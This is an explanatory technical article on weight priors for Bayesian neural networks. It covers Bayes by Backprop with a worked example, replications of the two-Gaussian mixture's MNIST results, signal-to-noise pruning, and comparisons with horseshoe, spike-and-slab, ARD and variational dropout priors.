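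Barber and Bishop, in *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks*, tested whether correlations between the weights matter. They predicted Boston house prices from 13 inputs, using a network with four hidden units, a single Gaussian prior, 128 training cases and 378 test cases. The mean squared test error was 0.33 with MacKay's approximation and 0.28 with independent Gaussians. Allowing the weights to vary together along one learned direction lowered it to 0.22. This was a first test on one data set, but adding correlations improved the error as much as switching from MacKay's approximation to independent Gaussians. A full set of correlations for the 521 weights of the peptide network would take 135,981 numbers, compared with 1,042 for Barber and Bishop's simpler form.

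### A mixture prior for transformers

Description length has returned as a possible training objective for transformers. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask which prior over the weights would reward a network for finding any regularity in the data, not only the kinds a particular prior favours. Their standard is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. They prove that a learned Gaussian mixture prior can meet this standard in the limit. For any data set, the lowest variational cost exceeds the shortest combined length of a program and its errors by at most a constant. The comparison is limited to programs that run within a time and memory limit, which rises with the number of layers and the length of the transformer's input.

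In the proof, a transformer imitates a general-purpose computer. A list of learned numbers placed before the input stores the program, with each number holding one bit as -1 or 1. The prior for these numbers is an equal mixture of two extremely narrow Gaussians at -1 and 1, so each program bit takes $\log 2$ nats, or one bit, to encode. Numbers that the program does not use keep the prior as their distribution and take no bits. The layers share their weights, so everything else adds only a constant.

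A single Gaussian prior can't do this. Under a unit Gaussian, a weight needs a KL divergence of at least 1.7 bits to store a sign that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The proof depends instead on a mixture whose means can move away from zero, as in soft weight-sharing. Shaw and colleagues also count the bits needed to send the mixture's parameters, which Hinton and van Camp left out.

The guarantee concerns the best possible solution, and training may not find it. To separate these two issues, Shaw and colleagues used parity, the task of telling whether a sequence of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. They trained on 100,000 sequences of up to 20 digits and tested on sequences of 21 to 40. They compared random starting weights with weights compiled from a hand-written program that flips a running bit each time it reads a one.

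| Start | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Cost of training errors (bits) | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Likelihood only | not applicable | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational, with mixture prior | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Variational, with mixture prior | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training sequence right. The hand-built network scores much better on the objective and is the only one that handles longer sequences. But from a random start, the optimiser Adam ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long as the hand-built network's. Sending the 100,000 answers directly, at one bit each, would have taken far fewer bits. Plain stochastic gradient descent ended with a slightly shorter description than Adam, about 2.6 million bits, but 158,000 of those bits encoded training errors, and it did no better than guessing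 on the longer sequences.

A smaller test suggests what went wrong. The network had to copy four binary digits, and its weights shared one learned mixture of three Gaussians. The hand-built solution needed 99 bits in all, while the best run from a random start needed 337. In the hand-built solution the prior had several narrow peaks, but from a random start the peaks merged into one wide peak, so every precise weight took many bits to encode.

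With the weight cost at full strength, the copying network had much the same problem as the peptide network. Its weight cost was under 3 bits, and it got only 54 per cent of the answers right. Multiplying the cost by 0.01 raised the accuracy to 100 per cent. Shaw and colleagues kept the multiplier fixed within each run and suggest that future work try changing it during training, which is how Hinton and van Camp had solved the problem.

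## How does Bayes by Backprop train a network under a fixed two-Gaussian prior?

Bayes by Backprop gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation, and at each training step it draws one random value per weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how the loss changes with each weight, then runs as usual on the network with the drawn weights. Training needs only the prior's density at the drawn values, so a mixture of two Gaussians is as easy to use as a single Gaussian. Hinton and van Camp had needed an upper bound to handle a mixture, and their calculation of the expected error worked only for networks with one hidden layer.

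### Sampling instead of integrals

Graves's 2011 paper *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* estimated the expected loss from randomly drawn weights instead of computing exact integrals. This works for almost any network that backpropagation can train. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to a weight's mean is the average derivative of the loss at the drawn values, which backpropagation computes. The derivative with respect to the variance is half the average second derivative, which backpropagation doesn't compute, so Graves replaced the second derivative with the square of the first.

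That substitution is exact if the network's predicted probabilities match the data. Otherwise it is biased, and averaging over more draws does not remove the error. Suppose a single training case gives one weight the loss $\tfrac92(w-2)^2$. The second derivative is 9 everywhere, but at $w=1$ the slope is $-9$ and its square is 81, so the estimate is nine times too large. Under a unit Gaussian prior, this error would reduce the best width for the weight from about 0.32 to about 0.11.

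Graves tested the method on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, using a network with 139,536 weights to recognise phonemes (speech sounds). The phoneme error rate was 27.1 per cent with no penalty, 27.4 per cent with an L2 penalty and 26.0 per cent with an L1 penalty. It fell to 23.8 per cent when each weight had a learned mean and width, under a single Gaussian prior that was also learned. Graves's poster on the work lists Gaussian mixture priors as future work.

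### One training step

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Charles Blundell and three colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed both the biased gradient and the restricted prior. Their variational posterior gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$. Training adjusts $\rho$ instead of $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ stays positive whatever value $\rho$ takes. With a $\mu$ and a $\rho$ for each weight, the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one.

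1. Draw a noise value $\epsilon$ for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1.
2. Set each weight to $w=\mu+\log(1+e^{\rho})\,\epsilon$.
3. Compute the cost at these weights, $f=\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$, where $q$ is the variational posterior and $p(w)$ the prior.
4. Compute the slopes of $f$ with respect to $\mu$ and $\rho$:

$$\Delta_\mu=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu},\qquad \Delta_\rho=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$

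5. Subtract $\alpha\Delta_\mu$ from $\mu$ and $\alpha\Delta_\rho$ from $\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Step 2 makes the gradient estimate unbiased. The random number $\epsilon$ comes from a distribution that doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\rho$, so the gradient of the average cost equals the average of the gradients at the individual draws. Others had already used this reparameterisation trick for random hidden units before Blundell and colleagues applied it to weights.

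To see the numbers, take the same loss of $\tfrac92(w-2)^2$ and the worked example's prior, with equal proportions and widths of 1 and $e^{-6}\approx0.0025$. The weight starts with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, which means $\rho\approx-2.252$. If the draw is $\epsilon=0.5$, the weight is 1.05. The three parts of the cost are then:

| Part of the cost | Value | Slope with respect to $w$ |
|---|---|---|
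| $\log q(w)$ | 1.26 | $-5.00$ |
| $-\log p(w)$ | 2.16 | 1.05 |
| Training loss | 4.06 | $-8.55$ |
| Total | 7.48 | $-12.50$ |

The cost also depends on $\mu$ directly, through $\log q$, with a slope of 5. So $\Delta_\mu=-12.5+5=-7.5$, which is the slope of the loss plus the slope of the negative log prior. For $\rho$, the gradient through the sampled weight is $-12.5\times0.5\times0.095=-0.59$ and the direct gradient is $-0.71$, so $\Delta_\rho\approx-1.31$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean moves from 1 to 1.075 and the width from 0.100 to 0.101.

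It takes more than one draw to estimate how precise the weight needs to be. With $\epsilon=-0.5$ the weight would have been 0.95, and the combined slope of the loss and prior would have been $-8.5$ instead of $-7.5$. The slope changes by 1 over a distance of 0.1, so the curvature is 10, of which 9 comes from the loss and 1 from the prior. Over many steps, the products of slope and noise adjust $\rho$ to this curvature without requiring a second derivative. The weight settles, on average, at a mean of 1.8 and a width of 0.32, the same values that the exact calculation gave for a unit Gaussian prior. The narrow Gaussian has no practical effect because the draws almost never come near zero.

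### Why any prior will do

The complexity cost is an average over draws from $q$, and with a mixture prior it has no exact formula. But Bayes by Backprop needs only $\log p(w)$ and its slope from the prior, evaluated at each drawn value of $w$. Computing $\log p(w)$ takes two Gaussian densities, one addition and one logarithm, and its slope is the mixture's pull towards zero.

But the estimate is noisy. In the example, the exact KL divergence is 3.00 nats, while the draw at $\epsilon=0.5$ gives 3.42 and a draw at $\epsilon=2$ would give 1.72. Blundell and colleagues compared sampling with the exact formula for priors that have one, and found neither better.

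The noise is worse for weights near the narrow Gaussian. For a weight with a mean of 0 and a width of 0.1, only about 7 per cent of draws fall within 0.0086 of zero, where the narrow Gaussian dominates. The prior's pull can reach about 1,000 on those draws, but it is below 0.3 on nearly all the others. Averaging several draws per step softens these rare, large pulls, and Blundell and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 draws.

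### The prior and its settings

Blundell and colleagues kept the prior fixed during training. They considered three values each for the broad width, the narrow width and the mixing proportions, giving 27 priors. They also considered three learning rates and four numbers of draws. The paper doesn't report which of the 27 priors did best.

Later users often choose much milder settings. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty methods, uses default widths of 0.1 and 1.5. With equal proportions, the two Gaussians are then equally responsible for a weight of 0.23, and moving a weight from zero into the broad Gaussian's range lowers its log prior density by 2.8 nats instead of 6. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and place the two-Gaussian prior on the entries of those matrices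 instead of on the weights. Each weight is then a sum of products of such entries. They still estimate the KL divergence by sampling, for the reason above.

Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent, and got worse results. In their explanation, the prior adapts before the posterior because it has a handful of parameters and the posterior has millions. The prior therefore fits the random starting weights and then holds the weights in that range. For example, a Gaussian fitted to starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.03 would pull a weight of 1 towards zero with a force of about 1,100, compared with 1 for a unit Gaussian.

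Graves had found mixed results. When each weight was a single value, learning the prior raised the phoneme error from 27.4 to 35.1 per cent for a Gaussian prior and from 26.0 to 49.0 per cent for a Laplace prior, apparently because both priors became far too narrow. Soft weight-sharing risks the same collapse. When each weight had a distribution, the learned Gaussian prior gave the lowest error of all the methods. Graves didn't run a fixed Gaussian prior with learned widths, so we can't tell from the experiment whether learning the prior helped there. MathWorks says its MATLAB example of the two-Gaussian prior lets the user either fix the variances or adjust them during training.

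### Sharing out the complexity cost

Networks train on small random batches of examples, called minibatches, but the complexity cost applies once to the whole data set. With $M$ minibatches per epoch, Graves charged each one $1/M$ of it. Blundell and colleagues found that an uneven division worked well, in which minibatch $i$ bears the share

$$\pi_i=\frac{2^{M-i}}{2^M-1}$$

The first minibatch's loss includes half of the KL term, the second's a quarter, and so on. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, there are 391 minibatches. The first ten include 99.9 per cent of the KL term, so the network trains on the other 381 with practically no prior. Blundell and colleagues argue that this suits the beginning of learning, when the data have hardly changed the weights yet, though the schedule starts again at every epoch. The shares add up to one, so if the weights stayed fixed during an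 epoch, the total gradient would be the same as with equal shares. Because the weights change after each minibatch, the two schedules can produce different final weights.

How the KL term is divided matters because the term is so large. *Uncertainty modeling in deep learning* (Deodato, 2019) points out that a Gaussian posterior can match one component of the mixture but never both. Every weight therefore adds to the KL term, even if it is useless. With the worked example's prior, each weight adds at least about 0.66 nats, so the largest network in the 2015 paper, with 2.4 million weights, has a KL term of at least 1.6 million nats. Listing the 50,000 correct labels would take only 115,000 nats, and no setting in the grid would bring the KL term below that.

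Graves had suggested that a network which compresses its training labels has probably learned real patterns. The speech network did so, needing 29 per cent of the bits required to list the labels directly, even with its weights included. The digit networks could not have compressed their labels this way, but they still classified new digits well. Most of the 1.6 million nats reflect the mismatch between a single Gaussian and a mixture, which adds a constant to the cost and doesn't affect training.

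### Recognising handwritten digits

The main test used MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Blundell and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose the settings, and tested on the 10,000 reserved for that purpose. Their networks had two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 units each. They compared Bayes by Backprop with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at every training step. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

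| Method | 400 units | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, one Gaussian | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, two-Gaussian mixture | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

The mixture did about as well as dropout. At 1,200 units the two differ by four images out of 10,000, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The mixture misclassified 46 fewer images than the single Gaussian at 400 units and 72 fewer at 1,200, and the test set is large enough for differences of that size to be real. However, the paper reports only one figure per network, with no spread over repeated runs.

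Performance got worse as the network grew under the single Gaussian prior, but not under the mixture. A plausible reason is noise from weights that the data don't need. Under a unit Gaussian prior, the KL penalty for such a weight is lowest when its distribution matches the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. If a unit has 1,200 of these weights coming in and each input is about 1, their combined noise has a standard deviation of 35. Narrowing one weight's distribution to a standard deviation of 0.0025 around zero gives a KL penalty of 5.5 nats under the unit Gaussian but only 0.69 under the mixture, which is about the lowest penalty a weight can have under that prior.

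By the same reasoning, a narrower single Gaussian would also have reduced the noise, so it seems a fairer comparison for the two-Gaussian prior. Blundell and colleagues don't report the width of their single Gaussian or how many widths they tried.

### Replications

The replications that compare the two priors directly don't show the mixture's advantage, though most are small student projects. If the advantage came from the prior itself, they should show it too.

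Three groups of master's students at Cambridge made posters about their attempts, all under the title of the original paper. Boom, Prévot and Sartori trained networks of two sizes with both priors, and the two priors' errors differed by three images at 400 units and by one at 1,200. Antorán and three fellow students, also at Cambridge, tried several priors on the 1,200-unit network, with results in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Antorán, Liu and colleagues). *Uncertainty Estimation*, by Nishikawa-Toomey, Saavedra and Kuwajerwala, describes a course project at the Mila institute in Montreal that also compared the priors. Deodato's master's thesis used a small convolutional network, for which MNIST is easier. The table gives errors as percentages of the test images.

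| Experiment | One Gaussian | Mixture | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blundell and colleagues, 400 units | 1.82 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Blundell and colleagues, 1,200 units | 2.04 | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| Boom and colleagues, 400 units | 1.61 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Boom and colleagues, 1,200 units | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.97 |
| Antorán and colleagues, 1,200 units | 2.60 | 2.38 | 1.58 |
| Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues | 3.2 | 3.4 | not comparable |
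| Deodato, convolutional network | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

None of them reproduces a gap of half a percentage point or more. Antorán and colleagues come closest, with the mixture misclassifying 22 fewer images, but both of their networks did much worse than ordinary training with a Gaussian penalty, and a Laplace prior did slightly better than the mixture, with an error of 2.28 per cent. The Montreal project's errors were above 3 per cent, which suggests that something went wrong in training, so its comparison is weak evidence.

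The poster by Boom, Prévot and Sartori is the most informative, because both of their priors beat ordinary training. Compared with the 2015 paper, their single Gaussian at 1,200 units made 55 fewer errors and their mixture made 18 more. Macijauskas, Sadiq and Bøe (2023) also got a lower error with the single Gaussian at 400 units, 1.61 per cent against the original 1.82. Much of the mixture's original advantage seems to have come from a weak single-Gaussian baseline. A careful search over the 27 priors might still restore some of that advantage, since students on a course can't tune as thoroughly as a company laboratory.

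The posters do agree that the method is fragile. Boom, Prévot and Sartori report high sensitivity to the initial weights and to the prior, and Macijauskas, Sadiq and Bøe write that initialisation "matters a lot". With the mixture prior, Chan, Lee and Wu got 2.01 per cent error at 400 units and 2.35 per cent at 1,200, both worse than their plain SGD results.

One reason to expect this is that the mixture prior gives a useless weight a low KL penalty at only two widths, 0.0025 and about 1. Under the worked example's prior, the penalty between them peaks at 2.8 nats, at a width of about 0.03. Training narrows the weight's distribution if its width starts below that peak and widens it if its width starts above. The starting value of $\rho$ can therefore decide whether millions of useless weights end up close to zero or noisy.

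### Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio

The trained means and widths also show which weights the network can do without. A weight's signal-to-noise ratio, $|\mu|/\sigma$, is low if the weight is probably near zero or if its value hardly matters. Graves derived this criterion from the ratio of the density of the weight's distribution at zero to its peak density, which is $e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$. Zero is therefore a likely value for weights with a small $|\mu|/\sigma$, and these can be removed. Graves suggested 0.83 as a safe threshold, at which zero is as likely as an average draw from the weight's distribution.

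Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a 1,200-unit network by this ratio and set the lowest ones to zero, without retraining.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24 |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29 |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39 |

The unpruned error is below the 1.32 per cent in the earlier table because this network comes from the end of training, while the earlier network was the one that did best on the validation images. Removing 98 per cent of the weights added 15 errors in 10,000.

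Blundell and colleagues found that weights drawn from their posterior covered a wider range than the weights of plain SGD or dropout, and that fewer of them lay near zero than under plain SGD, even though the prior includes a narrow Gaussian at zero. The network can still be pruned heavily because a useless weight can settle at the broader of the two widths that the prior penalises little. Its drawn values are then spread far from zero, so a rule that deleted small drawn values would miss it, but its ratio is low because its mean is small and its width is large. The ratios fell into two groups, and the 75 per cent cut-off lay between them.

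Graves removed up to 88.5 per cent of the weights, but the paper, contrasting its result with his, says he removed at most 11 per cent. His table lists the weights that remained, which were 11.5 per cent at the strictest threshold. Removing 88.5 per cent raised the phoneme error from 23.8 to 28.0 per cent, or to 24.5 per cent after retraining. Removing 78 per cent raised it only to 24.0 per cent, and retraining lowered it to 23.3 per cent, better than the full network.

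Heavy pruning doesn't depend on the mixture, since Graves did it with a single Gaussian prior. Deodato's thesis also removed almost 95 per cent of the weights under a unit Gaussian prior without losing accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent in an ordinary network pruned by weight size. The mixture did separate useful from useless weights more cleanly in the thesis. Signal-to-noise ratios formed two distinct groups under the mixture but showed no meaningful division under the single Gaussian.

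The pruning result has replicated better than the accuracy gap. When Macijauskas and colleagues removed 99.5 per cent of the weights, the error rose from 1.58 to 1.84 per cent. When Chan and colleagues removed 95 per cent from a 400-unit network, it rose from 2.59 to 2.75 per cent. Boom and colleagues removed 99 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell to 38 per cent when they removed 99.9 per cent. The exception is the Montreal project, where removing 98 per cent raised the error to 25.5 per cent with the mixture prior and 20.4 per cent with the single Gaussian.

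### Using the uncertainty

Blundell and colleagues tried two tasks in which the spread of the predictions matters as well as their average. In the first, a network learned a wavy curve from noisy points that covered only part of the input range. An ordinary network gave equally confident predictions where it had no data. Under Bayes by Backprop, the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior spread further apart away from the data, so the prediction interval widened. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues reproduced this on the toy curve but had trouble with a real data set from NASA, where the share of answers within two predicted standard deviations ranged from 11 to 99 per cent, depending on how much noise they assumed in the data.

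The second task was a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, picks an action and learns only the reward for that action. The agent saw the features of a mushroom and decided whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gave $-35$ half of the time and 5 otherwise, or $-15$ on average. Refusing gave 0. At each step the Bayesian agent drew weights from its posterior and took the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, which is called Thompson sampling. While the posterior is wide, different draws lead to different actions, so the agent explores. It explores less as the posterior narrows.

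This agent soon made almost no mistakes. A greedy agent, which always took the action with the highest predicted reward, ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. In the replication by Macijauskas and colleagues, however, the greedy agent tried both actions from the beginning, so how badly a greedy agent does probably depends on details such as its initial weights.

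## How do other sparsity-inducing priors compare with the two-Gaussian mixture?

Like the two-Gaussian mixture, most other priors that favour sparse networks are scale mixtures, in which each weight comes from a zero-mean Gaussian of random width. They differ from it in how much probability they place at or near zero, how fast their density falls off for large weights, and whether each weight has its own width or shares one with the rest of its unit. In tests on small networks, they reach similar accuracy but keep very different numbers of weights.

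| Prior or penalty | At zero | Pull on a large weight $w$ | Usually acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | High but finite density | $w/\sigma_b^2$, grows with the weight | Single weights |
| Spike-and-slab | Some probability on exactly zero | $w/\sigma_b^2$ for a Gaussian slab | Single weights |
| Horseshoe | Infinite density, no probability on zero itself | About $2/w$, fades | Single weights or units |
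| Log-uniform | Infinite total probability near zero | $1/w$, fades | Single weights or units |
| L0 penalty | Exact zeros | None | Units |

### A switch for every weight

The oldest of these priors comes from statistics. In 1988 Mitchell and Beauchamp proposed a prior for regression coefficients that puts some probability on exactly zero, the spike, and spreads the rest over a broad distribution, the slab. Each coefficient comes from the slab if its indicator $z_i$ is 1, which happens with probability $\pi_b$, and is zero if $z_i=0$. In 1993 George and McCulloch kept the indicator but replaced the spike with a narrow Gaussian.

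Averaging over the indicator gives exactly the two-Gaussian density, so the indicator changes nothing in MAP training. With the whole posterior, however, the indicator gives the probability that each weight is in use, called the inclusion probability. For the two-Gaussian version, this probability is the broad Gaussian's responsibility for the weight, averaged over the weight's posterior.

The one-weight example, with training loss $\tfrac a2(w-c)^2$, has an exact answer. With a spike at zero and a unit Gaussian slab, the odds that the weight is in use are

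$$\frac{P(z=1\mid D)}{P(z=0\mid D)}=\frac{\pi_b}{1-\pi_b}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a^2c^2}{2(1+a)}\right)$$

With $a=9$ and $\pi_b=\tfrac12$, the weight whose best value is 2 is almost certainly included. The weight whose best value is 0.1 has an inclusion probability of 25 per cent, because removing it barely changes the fit to the data. If only one weight in a hundred came from the slab, this probability would fall to 0.3 per cent.

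The inclusion probability passes one half once the best value exceeds 0.53, whereas MAP training under the narrow-and-broad mixture favoured keeping the weight only above about 1.2. The thresholds differ because MAP training compares the heights of the posterior's two peaks, while the inclusion probability compares the areas under them, which stay finite even for an exact spike.

Computation is difficult because each combination of indicators defines a different sparse network, and a network with only 300 weights has about $10^{90}$ combinations.

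### The horseshoe: infinitely many widths

The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott introduced in 2009, replaces the two widths with a continuous range:

$$w_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2\lambda_i^2),\qquad \lambda_i\sim C^+(0,1),\qquad \tau\sim C^+(0,\tau_0^2)$$

Here $C^+(0,1)$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell curve with very heavy tails. The global scale $\tau$ pulls all the weights towards zero, and the local scale $\lambda_i$ lets a few of them stay large. About 6 per cent of local scales exceed 10, and another 6 per cent are below 0.1.

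To see what this does to a weight, fix its width. The average of its posterior is then $(1-\kappa)c$, where $c$ is the value that fits the data best and $\kappa$ is the shrinkage factor:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+z^2\lambda^2},\qquad z^2=a\tau^2$$

A factor of 1 means complete shrinkage and 0 means none. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the density that the half-Cauchy implies for this factor:

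$$p(\kappa)=\frac1\pi\cdot\frac{z}{(z^2-1)\kappa+1}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}}$$

For $z=1$ this curve is high at both ends and low in the middle, like a horseshoe. The two-Gaussian mixture allows only two values of $\kappa$. The table compares the priors for $a=9$, with equal mixture proportions and widths of 0.0025 and 10.

| Prior | Almost no shrinkage ($\kappa<0.1$) | In between | Almost complete shrinkage ($\kappa>0.9$) |
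|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Horseshoe, $z=1$ | 20.5% | 59.0% | 20.5% |
| Horseshoe, $z=0.1$ | 2.1% | 16.4% | 81.5% |

The horseshoe therefore separates useful from useless weights less sharply, but it has one main setting, $\tau_0$, instead of three. Arnstad and colleagues choose $\tau_0$ using a rule by Piironen and Vehtari, which is based on a guess at the number of relevant inputs. If 4 of 10 inputs matter, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 examples, the rule gives $\tau_0\approx0.067$. The sum of $1-\kappa$ over the weights estimates how many are in use, much as the sum of the inclusion probabilities does for spike-and-slab.

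The horseshoe barely shrinks large weights. With $\tau=1$, its pull toward zero on a weight of 10 is about 0.2, compared with 10 for a Gaussian of width 1. Weights that the data determine poorly can therefore become enormous and slow down sampling. The regularised horseshoe, also by Piironen and Vehtari, limits the variance $\tau^2\lambda_i^2$ to at most $c^2$, where $c$ is now the width of a slab, which in effect restores the broad Gaussian. Neither version produces exact zeros, so pruning still needs a threshold.

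### Fitting one width per weight

Automatic relevance determination also gives each weight, or each group of weights, its own prior width. It fits the widths to the data by empirical Bayes instead of placing a prior on them. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017) traces the method to MacKay and Neal, who used one width per input in small networks, and to Tipping, who used one per weight in linear models.

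In the one-weight example, the prior variance that makes the data most probable is

$$\sigma^2=\max\!\left(0,\;c^2-\frac1a\right)$$

For the weight whose best value is 2, the fitted variance is 3.89 and the weight's average is 1.94, closer to 2 than the 1.8 that weight decay gave. For the weight whose best value is 0.1, the fitted variance is zero, so the weight is exactly zero. A weight stays nonzero only if setting it to zero would raise the training loss by more than half a nat.

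That threshold is low. If a weight is useless and the loss describes the noise correctly, noise alone scatters its best value around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt a$. The fitted variance is then above zero about 32 per cent of the time, and the method keeps the weight in those cases. Molchanov and colleagues also warn that fitting so many prior parameters to the data risks overfitting.

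### Variational dropout

Variational dropout gets a similar effect from a fixed prior. Instead of switching units off, Gaussian dropout multiplies values in the network by random numbers with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. When the noise acts on each weight separately, a weight with mean $\theta$ has the distribution $\mathcal N(\theta,\alpha\theta^2)$, which one can treat as its variational posterior. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), Kingma, Salimans and Welling showed that Gaussian dropout training is then variational training under the prior

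$$p(w)\propto\frac{1}{|w|}$$

Under the log-uniform prior, a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. The KL term depends only on $\alpha$, the variance of the multiplicative noise on the weights, so when $\alpha$ is fixed the noise is the only regulariser. Kingma and colleagues learned $\alpha$ but capped it at 1, because larger values made the gradients too noisy.

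Molchanov and colleagues removed that limit and gave every weight its own $\alpha$. They reduced the gradient noise by training the standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt\alpha\,|\theta|$ directly, and approximated the KL term by

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\tfrac1\alpha\right)+0.636\,\big(1-s(1.873+1.487\log\alpha)\big)$$

where $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Since $\alpha$ is one over the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, this is a charge for precision. A weight with a ratio of 1 costs 0.43 nats, one with a ratio of 10 costs 2.9 and one with a ratio of 100 costs 5.2. The size of the weight makes no difference, whereas under the two-Gaussian mixture it decides which Gaussian applies.

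For a weight that the network doesn't need, training favours a very large $\alpha$. That would add noise to the predictions unless $\theta$ also goes to zero, so training drives both the mean and the standard deviation towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues removed weights with $\log\alpha$ above 3, or a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.22, whereas Graves's threshold for that ratio was 0.83.

In a standard fully connected digit-recognition network with layers of 784, 300 and 100 units, the method kept one weight in 68, and the error rose from 1.64 to 1.92 per cent. In a standard small convolutional network for the same task, it kept one weight in 280, and the error fell from 0.80 to 0.75 per cent. In a larger convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it kept one weight in 48, and the error stayed at 7.3 per cent.

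Training larger networks from random weights removed too many weights too early. Molchanov and colleagues either started from a trained network or gradually raised the coefficient of the KL term from zero, as Hinton and van Camp had done.

They also gave the training images random labels. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised these labels, while variational dropout removed every weight, leaving a network that predicted a constant. This was the right result, since the images carried no information about the labels.

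### A prior that is not a probability distribution

The log-uniform density has infinite mass both near zero and in the tails. Some priors with infinite mass still give a valid posterior, but Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that this one generally does not. If the network gives the data non-zero probability when a weight is zero, it also does so throughout a small interval around zero. The prior has infinite mass in that interval, so the posterior does too. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017).

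Hron and colleagues show that cutting the prior off at a smallest and largest weight size, as a computer's number format does anyway, makes the posterior depend on the cut-offs. Their example is a model with one weight $w$, which gives the label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and a single observation of that label. When the smallest allowed size is 0.001, their formula gives the following posterior means.

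| Largest allowed weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | about 48,000 |

This objection doesn't affect the compression results, which depend only on the training objective and the measured error. The KL term's undefined constant doesn't affect training, and Hron and colleagues prove that the term always increases with the signal-to-noise ratio, so it is a reasonable penalty. But the method is then penalised maximum likelihood, like the lasso. Its uncertainty estimates no longer have their usual meaning, and the description-length argument doesn't explain its sparsity.

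*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) replaces the improper prior with one that has a second level of random variables and keeps the match with Gaussian dropout. Another 2018 variant, which *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes, gives each weight a Gaussian prior and learns the prior's width, which is automatic relevance determination again. With the best width, the KL term is exactly $\tfrac12\log(1+1/\alpha)$, the main part of the formula above. The two penalties never differ by more than about 0.64 nats per weight, so the sparsity doesn't seem to need the improper prior.

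### Removing whole units

Deleting scattered weights reduces memory and computation by less than it reduces the number of weights, because a computer has to store the position of each remaining weight and most hardware multiplies full matrices. Deleting a unit removes a whole row or column of a weight matrix, which leaves a smaller matrix to store and multiply.

A prior can remove whole units if all the weights attached to a unit share a random width. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez (2017) used a horseshoe prior this way in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* to learn how many units a layer needs. They obtained smaller networks with predictions about as good as those of other methods. Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2018) note in *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* that a second team proposed the idea independently. *Interpretable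 Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care* (2019) used a horseshoe prior in which all the weights leaving an input share a width, so that the network selected among its input features.

In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, also from 2017, Louizos, Ullrich and Welling tried a horseshoe prior and a log-uniform prior on the shared widths. They compared both with variational dropout and soft weight-sharing on the same two digit-recognition networks. The table gives the share of weights left and how many times smaller pruning alone made the stored network.

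| Method | Fully connected: weights left | Times smaller | Convolutional: weights left | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational dropout, single weights | 2.2% | 21 | 0.7% | 63 |
| Soft weight-sharing | 4.3% | 12 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Log-uniform, whole units | 10.8% | 9 | 0.9% | 108 |
| Horseshoe, whole units | 10.6% | 9 | 0.6% | 156 |

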